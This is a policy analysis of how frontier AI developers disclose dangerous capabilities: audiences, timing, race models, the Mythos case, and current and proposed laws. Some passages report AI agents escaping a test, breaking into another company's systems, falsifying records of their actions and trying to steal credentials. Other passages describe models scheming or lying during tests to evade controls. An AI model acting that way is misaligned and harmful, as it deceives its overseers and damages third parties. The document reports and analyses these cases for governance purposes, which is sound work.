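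Access was still useful there because METR could compare Anthropic's public and confidential statements, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. In the public edition of its August report, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the confidential edition, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but readers would probably have inferred a lower figure from it.

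Both companies accepted evaluators voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies taking part in a voluntary system risk embarrassment and lawsuits, while those that refuse are protected. A developer deciding whether to admit evaluators therefore faces much the same choice as one deciding whether to run a test it must report. Requiring every leading developer to admit evaluators would remove the advantage of refusing.

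## Choosing who receives the disclosure and when

In the worked example, the developer must disclose its evidence to the regulator and the public at the same time. A law could instead require the developer to report to the regulator alone, to people who can repair whatever the model threatens, or to other developers, with a different date for each. The choice matters because the same test result can help a software company fix a flaw, help a criminal exploit it, and show a competitor how far ahead the developer is.

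### What each audience can do with a report

Only public disclosure lets people judge a release for themselves. The public in the worked example accepts unconditional release only after seeing proof that the model is low-danger. Independent researchers can also check the developer's claims. But a developer can't choose who reads a public report or take it back, so attackers and competitors can read it too.

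A confidential report to the regulator can contain much more than a public one. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell only governments about their training data, hardware and upcoming training runs. The public then has to trust the regulator, because a single approval doesn't show whether the regulator approves only low-danger models or approves everything. Secrecy is also hard to keep, because if people know that the regulator follows the evidence, they can infer the test result from its decision to hold a model back.

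Defenders are people who can reduce the harm a model could do, such as the maintainers of software it can break into. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that a US government office collect reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to the agencies and companies that can respond, before the public hears of them. The idea comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first.

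Notifying defenders early can also make a policy acceptable. In the worked example, the developer has to pay at least 5 before the others will accept safeguards on a high-danger model. If defenders could halve the harm that remains, 3 would be enough. However, each additional recipient may leak the report, and some may be unable to act on it.

Other developers can check their own models for the same fault. Kolt and colleagues suggest that only developers who contribute reports should receive them, so that nobody benefits without sharing. Developers would exchange information about risks and safeguards, but not about how they build their models. They acknowledge that the two are hard to separate. For example, competitors who receive evidence that a model can find new software flaws could also infer that the developer's research is going well.

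### When rivals learn where they stand

Learning about each other's capabilities can make competitors more careful or more reckless. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. Each state starts with a fixed capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s. The winner then uses the technology, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally.

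A state gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins and succeeds, where η measures enmity. When η is 1, a state considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The first state wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

Here m is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 50% of the time if m is 0, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20. Decisiveness tends to be low when a field is new and luck matters a lot, and high when everyone knows what work remains.

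The model compares three situations:

- **Unknown capabilities.** Neither state knows even its own capability. Neither can tell whether cutting corners would pay, so both choose the same level of safety.
- **Private capabilities.** Each state knows only its own capability. A strong state expects to win and can afford to be careful, while a weak one cuts corners to stay in the race.
- **Public capabilities.** Both states know both capabilities, and their choices depend on the gap between them.

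The public case is easiest to calculate when decisiveness is unlimited, so that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. If enmity is 0.9, a leader with a capability lead of 0.9 chooses full safety. With a lead of 0.45, it chooses a safety level of 0.5. With a lead of 0.09, it chooses only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

Revealing capabilities can therefore reduce competition or intensify it. States that find they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one has little chance of overtaking the stronger one, but states that find they are close cut back on safety to get ahead.

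Private information is more dangerous when decisiveness is low or moderate, but public information can be more dangerous when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public information became the more dangerous of the two at a decisiveness of 6. When decisiveness is very high, the danger under private information comes mainly from weak winners, and a weak state wins only if its rival is also weak. Under public information, the danger comes from close races, which can be more common than races between two weak states. The race is always at least as safe when neither state knows its own strength as when each knows only its own, so telling a state its strength can reduce the risk only if its rival learns it too.

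Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production, and American officials, who believed they were behind, rushed to catch up. They discovered the mistake by 1961, when the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented that race. The public launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, showed the Americans that they were slightly behind in a close race, and they sped up. Both examples fit the model, but they don't test it because they were chosen to illustrate it.

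If the model is right, AI developers should publish their capabilities while progress is still largely a matter of luck, and be more careful towards the end of a close race. But it is hard to know which stage the race has reached. In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading AI laboratories regularly published their capabilities and still invested in safety, as the model predicts for a race that isn't very decisive. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published charts that include unreleased AI models, so each now has a better idea of how close the other is.

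### How a warning can speed up a rival

Emery-Xu and colleagues take what the rivals know as given. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, lets a laboratory decide whether to reveal a danger, knowing that a competitor will be watching. The model has five steps:

1. A laboratory tests its model and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It also knows privately whether its research has reached an advanced stage. Advanced laboratories find such evidence more often.
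2. If it finds evidence, it can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning proves the danger but says nothing directly about the laboratory's progress. Preparing one costs some laboratories more than others.
3. Defenders act on the warning, which makes an accident less likely.
4. A rival also sees the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research. The danger is a reason to hold back, while the chance that the laboratory is advanced is a reason to catch up.
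5. If the rival speeds up, an accident becomes more likely and the laboratory may lose its lead. An advanced laboratory has more to lose.

Advanced laboratories therefore stay silent more often than less advanced ones with the same evidence. The rival knows this, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress than it would otherwise. It may still speed up, but often not after every warning. If it always did, so few advanced laboratories would issue warnings that speeding up to catch them would not be worthwhile.

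In Ding's numerical illustration, 70% of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and a rival gains by speeding up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60% likely to be advanced. A rival that speeds up reduces an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3 and any other laboratory's by 1. Preparing a warning reduces the laboratory's payoff by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. The return to reporting is what a laboratory gains from a warning, including a lower risk of an accident to itself and any outside reward, before subtracting these losses.

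If the return is 4, the rival speeds up after 60.61% of warnings. An advanced laboratory therefore expects to lose 3 × 0.6061 = 1.82 from issuing a warning, so it issues one only if preparing it costs less than 4 − 1.82 = 2.18. For other laboratories, the cost limit is 3.39, so 18% of the advanced laboratories that find a danger report it, compared with 28% of the others. Advanced laboratories issue 60% of the warnings, the share at which the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not.

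The table shows how the return changes the outcome when public warnings are the only option. The last column compares accident risk with the risk when nobody can issue warnings.

| Return to reporting | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 11.4% | −0.0202 |
| 2.475 (safest) | 37.5% | −0.0394 |
| 4 | 60.61% | −0.0244 |
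| 7 | 100% | +0.0767 |

The changes are small because warnings are rare. Defenders reduce the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points when they act on a warning, and a rival that speeds up adds 4 points. At a return of 4, the rival speeds up after 60.61% of warnings, so the average warning changes the risk by 0.6061 × 4 − 3 = −0.58 points. Since 4.24% of projects lead to a warning, the overall change is the −0.0244 in the table. At a return of 7, the rival speeds up after every warning, so each one adds 4 − 3 = 1 point, and 7.67% of projects lead to one.

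A laboratory would suffer from an accident too, so without an outside reward it issues a warning only if the protection outweighs the added danger from the rival. Voluntary warnings therefore reduce the risk. A reward leads laboratories to issue warnings they would otherwise have withheld, but if the reward is large, some of these warnings can do more harm than good.

When the return rises from 2.475 to 4, the rival speeds up much more often. An official who checked only the published warnings might not notice, because laboratories issue more warnings, all still true, and advanced laboratories still issue 60% of them.

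### Adding a confidential channel

Now suppose laboratories can also report to defenders without the rival finding out. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it reduces accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, and its return is 3.75 instead of 4. With both options available, the chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning falls from 60.61% to 8.33%. Accident risk falls by 0.1593 points, more than six times as much as with public warnings alone.

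The rival speeds up less often because advanced laboratories can now avoid this response by reporting confidentially, which lowers their return by only 0.25. If the rival sped up after more than 0.25 / 3 = 8.33% of public warnings, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from laboratories that weren't advanced, and the rival would have no reason to chase them. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report use the confidential channel, and the rest warn publicly.

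Ding assumes that the confidential channel never leaks, that there is one rival with one decision to make, and that the laboratory's lead is small enough for the rival to close. News of a lead too large to close would discourage the rival. Defenders in the model also respond to every warning the same way. When rivals differ in how much it costs them to speed up, larger rewards raise the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories, but by less than they would if rivals didn't react. The probabilities and payoffs are all invented, so the sixfold improvement illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how large the effect would be in practice.

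### What this means for mandatory reports

A law requiring every laboratory to publish its dangerous findings would stop advanced laboratories from staying silent, but it would also stop the rival from discounting the warnings. In Ding's illustration, the rival would know that 70% of the reports came from advanced laboratories and would speed up after every one.

We can use the same figures to compare four reporting rules. The first two rows are Ding's results at a return of 4. The other two follow from his figures if a fifth of projects find a danger, as he assumes, and every laboratory obeys the law.

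| Rule | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Voluntary, public only | −0.0244 |
| Voluntary, public or confidential | −0.1593 |
| Mandatory, public | +0.20 |
| Mandatory, confidential | −0.40 |

In this illustration, mandatory reporting is the best of the four rules if the reports are confidential and the worst if they are public. The mandatory public rule does badly only because a rival that speeds up adds more risk (4 points) than defenders remove (3 points). If defenders removed 5 points, the same rule would lower the risk by 0.20 points. A regulator considering publication should ask how much risk defenders could remove by using the report, and whether it must be public for them to do so.

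The table leaves out the cost of preparing reports, which averages 6 and so exceeds the return for many laboratories. It also assumes that laboratories run the same tests under every rule, but a duty to report can discourage testing.

Kolt and colleagues propose sharing evidence of dangerous capabilities with other developers. Ding's result also raises a problem for this proposal, since these are the readers most likely to speed up. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the developer's name from some reports, but they acknowledge that readers may be able to guess it from the tests, which seems likely with only a few leading developers. It would be safer to tell competitors how a safeguard failed and how to fix it, without telling them what the model can do.

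### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic told some audiences more than others.

Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic was also discussing the model's abilities with US officials. The public got test scores, a general warning and details of some flaws that had already been fixed.

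Anthropic withheld the rest because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed. For many of these, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the withheld details. Once it publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had those details in April.

The warning clearly helped defenders, but they had limited capacity to respond. In a May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It had disclosed an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, and some fixes may have gone uncounted. But some maintainers, who are often volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. Unlike the defenders in Ding's model, who respond fully to every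 warning, these defenders had a backlog.

Rivals followed with cybersecurity models of their own. On 14 April, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives security professionals less restricted models, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). On 7 May, it announced a limited preview of a successor, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). InternetUA's *Відповідь Mythos* (2026) reports that by 22 June the full version had scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. A week later, Mallett's *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (2026) reported that a Chinese model could match Mythos at finding flaws.

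Several observers inferred that OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic. Willison (2026), in a note on *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, wrote that GPT-5.4-Cyber appeared to be "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) described it the same way. The dates fit this reading, but OpenAI had started its programme in February and said in April that it was preparing for more capable models over the next few months. Anthropic had also predicted that other companies would soon have similar models, so the arrival of such models by June doesn't show that the warning made them come sooner.

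Ding concludes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Finding out would require comparing what OpenAI did with its plans from before 7 April. It would also require separating faster research from wider access for defenders, since only faster research is the dangerous reaction in his model. The evidence that OpenAI reacts to news of progress in general is better. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

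The case differs from Ding's model in two other ways. Anthropic published its AI model's test scores together with the warning, so rivals didn't have to infer its progress. Its launch partners also included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop AI models themselves. Such companies can be both defenders and rivals, so a channel that reaches them isn't confidential in the sense Ding's model requires.

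### When to report, and how much to say

In 2024, developers often told outsiders about a model's dangerous capabilities only when they released it, or later. Pistillo and Stix (2024) argue in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that this left governments too little time to prepare. They note that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May of that year but did not publish the report on its safety tests until August.

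One proposal is to divide each dangerous capability into the simpler skills a model needs first, and to group these skills into zones leading up to a "red line". For example, an AI system must be able to reason about itself and the people who oversee it before it can scheme against its developers. Later it might learn to lie about its goals during tests. Developers would report each skill to a government AI safety institute as soon as their tests found it. The institute would guard reports more closely as the skills approached the red line, and would alert institutes in other countries that could keep the information secure.

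Early reports can be useful even if they don't change the regulator's decision. In the worked example, a finding that raised the chance of high danger from 0.3 to 0.36 would leave the regulator's choice of safeguards unchanged, but it could give defenders several more months to prepare. But most capable models will have the earliest skills on such a list, so an institute could receive many uninformative reports. A model might also gain several skills in one training run and skip most of the warnings.

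Kolt and colleagues left open whether reports should be due on fixed dates or when a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk, and whether governments should receive them before other developers do. The race model, Ding's results and the Mythos case suggest the following order.

| Moment | What to report | Who hears first | What to keep from the public for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned computing power, planned tests, and the response to each result | Regulator | Schedule and training methods |
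| Before internal use | First test results and controls on staff use | Regulator, and defenders if there is something to fix | Signs of how advanced the research is |
| Before release | Full results for the version to be released | Regulator and defenders, then the public | Unfixed flaws and working attacks |
| After an incident | What happened and who may be affected | People who can limit the damage, and the regulator | Details that would help someone repeat it |

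Before training, the developer can report only its plans, but this is the best time to agree on what will follow from each test result.

A report before internal use matters because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. A rival would also learn more about the developer's progress from this report than from any other, so the case for keeping it confidential is strongest.

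Customers will soon discover much of what a model can do once it is released, so secrecy at that point protects less of the developer's lead. The public also needs the results to decide whether to accept the release. Anthropic went further by publishing a 244-page report on Mythos Preview, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

After an incident, the people affected need to know quickly, even if the cause has to stay secret for a while. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers also report near misses. Other developers can use these reports to look for the same fault in their own systems. A report about a failure probably reveals less about a developer's lead than a report about a new capability.

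Confidentiality also needs an end date, or a developer could use it to hide bad findings indefinitely. In computer security, the finder of a flaw normally publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available if that comes sooner. The deadline presses the software's maker to fix the flaw and gives users time to install the fix. A similar deadline would suit AI findings that someone can fix in a few months. A model's ability to help make a biological weapon has no such fix, so a regulator could publish the fact that it had received a report and withhold the contents for longer. Evaluators with a right to publish provide a further check on developers.

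The 2024 proposals were meant to build on an American system that required developers to report safety test results to the government. That system rested on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Companies have since built their own channels to defenders. In October 2026 Anthropic began letting security teams apply for three levels of access to its most capable models, and it moved the Glasswing members into one of them. OpenAI relies more on automated identity checks because it doesn't think anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

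OpenAI's approach can reach more defenders, but having more recipients also makes it more likely that an attacker is among them. In both cases the developer decides who receives help, whereas *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* gave that job to a government office. A developer may know best who can use its model safely, but it also has a commercial reason to favour its customers and leave out its competitors. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large projects of this kind.

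## Current laws and what each side has accepted

Several governments now require AI developers to disclose some of what they know about their models. To compare these laws, it helps to ask what a developer must disclose, to whom, and when, how anyone verifies the disclosure, and what the regulator may do with it. A law that only requires disclosure does not stop a developer from releasing a model it has reported to be dangerous.

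### Laws already passed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the Act.

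| Question | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer disclose? | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, serious incidents | Safety framework, serious incidents | Safety framework, full risk report on each model, serious incidents |
| To whom? | The public; incidents and risks from internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public; incidents go to the state | The Commission's AI Office |
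| When? | By release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; internal use every three months | Incidents within 72 hours | Risk report by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days under the code |
| How does anyone verify it? | Penalties for false statements, protection for whistleblowers | Penalties for false statements, a state office that assesses developers | The AI Office can demand documents and test the model |
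| What may the regulator do? | Seek fines | Seek fines | Impose fines; have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

California's and New York's laws rely on disclosure, and Illinois has passed a similar law. The EU also requires disclosure, but it can limit a model because of what its regulators learn. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

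SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the developer commits in its framework to withholding a model that fails a certain test, it breaks the law by releasing that model. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any.

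A developer may also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published. It must describe and justify what it removed, and keep the full version for five years.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less. The law therefore doesn't require Anthropic to report on those models, although the company publishes reports on them anyway. From January 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definition of the models it covers. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

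### Proposals that would let the government block a model

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer disclose? | Evidence for an outside evaluation | Evidence for an outside evaluation | Evidence that government evaluators gather inside the company |
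| To whom? | Independent verifiers and the regulator | Independent verifiers and the regulator | The regulator |
| When? | On terms the regulator sets | Before release | Before internal use and before release |
| How does anyone verify it? | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government tests |
| What may the regulator do? | Block a dangerous model, but not set binding safety standards | Refuse approval | Set binding standards, block a model, limit how fast capabilities grow |

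None of the three proposals is law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original version, has not formally joined the new one. Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors had published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

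Under the MONITOR Act, the default would be to hold the model, as in the worked example, because a developer could not release it without approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could release the model unless the regulator blocked it. If the evidence is clear, both Acts lead to the same result. If the developer has no evidence, or hides it, the MONITOR Act's licensing system would keep the model off the market, while the FRONTIER Act's blocking system would allow its release by default.

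A regulator also needs powers between approval and a ban. In the worked example, a regulator that can only allow or block an untested model will block it, although all three parties would do better if the model were allowed with safeguards. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing these intermediate powers, since the government could set safety standards and require a certain level of human oversight.

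The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but point out that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have cancelled state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress has been slow to act. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

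California may move sooner. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on 18 November, recommends that the state set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under its proposals, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would have to pass most of these measures. Newsom has already signed two narrower bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

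### What the first reports revealed

The best-documented report so far concerns the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI told the AI Office as well as the public. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 AI agents involved joined the attack, and some agents falsified records of their actions.

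The Act may not have required this report. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI products before they added rules for general-purpose models. LawAI thinks that only harm to property could plausibly cover the break-in, but that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding.

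The Act also may not cover the model mainly responsible for the incident, an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, because it was not on the EU market. But the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol too, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way. That gave the AI Office a stronger claim to a report.

OpenAI did not report an earlier incident. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public store of software packages, with hundreds of uploads. Some tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The AI Office therefore can't assume it hears about every serious incident, even from a company that signed the code.

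SB 53 would not cover many such cases. Three of its four kinds of reportable incident require that somebody has already been harmed. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but it counts only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI says a developer can't judge with confidence.

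California's confidential reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so nobody outside government can yet say what they contained. The first annual summary, due from January 2027, will cover incidents only in anonymised and combined form. It will leave out the quarterly reports on risks from internal use, which may be the most informative ones. The known European record consists of one report, about an incident OpenAI had itself announced, and at least one omission.

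### What developers have supported and opposed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, in September 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 1047 would have required safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, the ability to shut a model down completely, and incident reports within 72 hours. It also would have based penalties on the cost of the computing power used for training. SB 53 has none of these provisions.

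| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said "its benefits likely outweigh its costs" | Endorsed it before it passed |
| OpenAI | Opposed it, preferring federal rules | Did not endorse it, and asked the state to accept compliance with other frameworks |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step after the governor signed it |

OpenAI got part of what it asked for in August 2025, when it urged Newsom to treat companies that signed the EU's code, or a safety agreement with a federal agency, as complying with state rules. The final law lets a company follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's if the state finds them at least as strict. It has no similar provision for the EU's code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign.

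Developers became more supportive of SB 53 as the bill became weaker. An earlier version required outside audits, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers*. An analysis for a California Assembly committee says that later changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that safety and liability provisions were removed after lobbying by technology companies. Late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify for whistleblower protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). This matters because the law has few ways besides whistleblowers to catch a false report.

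The remaining requirements placed little burden on the leading companies. According to the law's preamble, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the participation condition was easy to meet for them. In its endorsement, which the explainer *Landmark laws for AI transparency* links to, Anthropic also warned that without a legal duty, competition could lead companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. A company that already discloses a lot benefits from a law that requires its rivals to do the same.

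Support for SB 53 doesn't prove that a company preferred it to no law. By 2025, the realistic alternative may have been another bill like SB 1047, or different rules in every state. A company that expects to be regulated may back the mildest bill available, even if it would have rejected that bill without the threat of a stricter one.

Developers' positions moved again in 2026. In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. This is a critic's reading of a leaked draft, but it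 suggests that a company's support for one disclosure law is a poor guide to its views on a power to block models.

Technology companies that don't lead the field may have more to lose. Trade associations opposed SB 813, the bill on independent verification, while AI safety groups supported it, according to another California Assembly analysis.

### A proposed limit on capabilities

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a proposal that went further than any of these laws. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

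An agreement like this needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which is calculated from a model's average loss L when it predicts text:

perplexity = e^L.

A perplexity of 8 means that a model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum allowed perplexity.

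The measure has some advantages for a regulator. It is a single number that anyone with access to the model and an agreed set of texts can calculate, and developers already track it closely.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that relying on it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Such training can add capability without lowering perplexity.

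For example, a perplexity limit set between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5, the less capable of the two, and allowed o3.

This fails the incentive condition, because a developer could comply with the limit and still build what it was meant to prevent. A combination of measures might be harder to evade, but companies would then have to agree on how to weight them. The company ahead on a measure would reach the limit first, so each company has a reason to favour measures on which it trails.

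The SAFE AI Act would let the government require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check than limits on capabilities, but developers keep finding ways to build more capable systems with less computing power.

### What regulators can find out and do

Under SB 53, a developer reporting an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services has to give only the date, the reason it counts as reportable, whether the model was in internal use, and a brief description. LawAI points out that the law does not let the office order a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The quarterly reports on internal use contain only the assessments that a developer chooses to carry out, so a company can limit what the state learns by doing fewer or less thorough assessments.

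LawAI recommends that developers report events anyone can recognise, such as a model attacking another computer system or getting round its own controls, whether or not harm follows. Under its proposal, the state could demand records and testimony and examine the systems involved with the help of outside experts. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents, making it harder to avoid a report by not looking. The office could warn other developers confidentially, which SB 53 does not allow.

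Advocacy groups want regulators to have authority over AI companies as well as information about them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a federal law should let agencies set and enforce safety standards. It also calls for a legal remedy against companies that release models with unreasonable catastrophic risks.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a registration system that falls between disclosure and licensing. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose the computing power and data used for training, the tests they had run, and what they knew about each model's capabilities and risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard to register. But businesses that bought access to an unregistered model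 would face penalties, as employers do for hiring people who aren't allowed to work. The government could then halt a model's use by suspending its registration.

Hadfield supports a registry mainly because governments can't regulate AI they don't know about. Registry staff would learn what the whole industry is building and could become the core of a future regulator. In the worked example's terms, registration leaves release as the fallback until the government finds a reason to change it. Registration would take some engineering, because buyers might need to check a model's status every time they used it. Hadfield also advised California on its November recommendations.

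The EU has wider powers than any American state, but the Commission has said it will focus on whether companies follow the code and give signatories "increased trust". LawAI suggests extending similar treatment to companies that report all their incidents. That would reward disclosure, but a regulator known to be lenient may find it harder to deter concealment.

American officials have become more willing to intervene. Newsom vetoed a bill requiring audits and shutdown capability in 2024, but his administration recommended versions of both in 2026. A White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. They describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Newsom's office calls the federal approach voluntary. If participation is voluntary,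 a company could refuse, and the administration's powers over it would be uncertain.

### What the public says it wants

In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. A December 2026 poll cited by Hashim and colleagues found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown in AI. Responses were more divided in a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, described by Bommasani and colleagues, in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. The surveys asked different questions of different people, so their results don't measure how much opinion has changed.

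They also can't show whether learning about a model's capabilities makes people support stricter rules. To test that, researchers have to give different information to randomly chosen groups. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang did something close to this in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*. They told American adults that advanced AI would arrive by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, and found that support for job retraining and a basic income hardly changed. But they varied the date rather than the AI's capabilities, and asked about help for workers rather than limits on developers. People might react differently to evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

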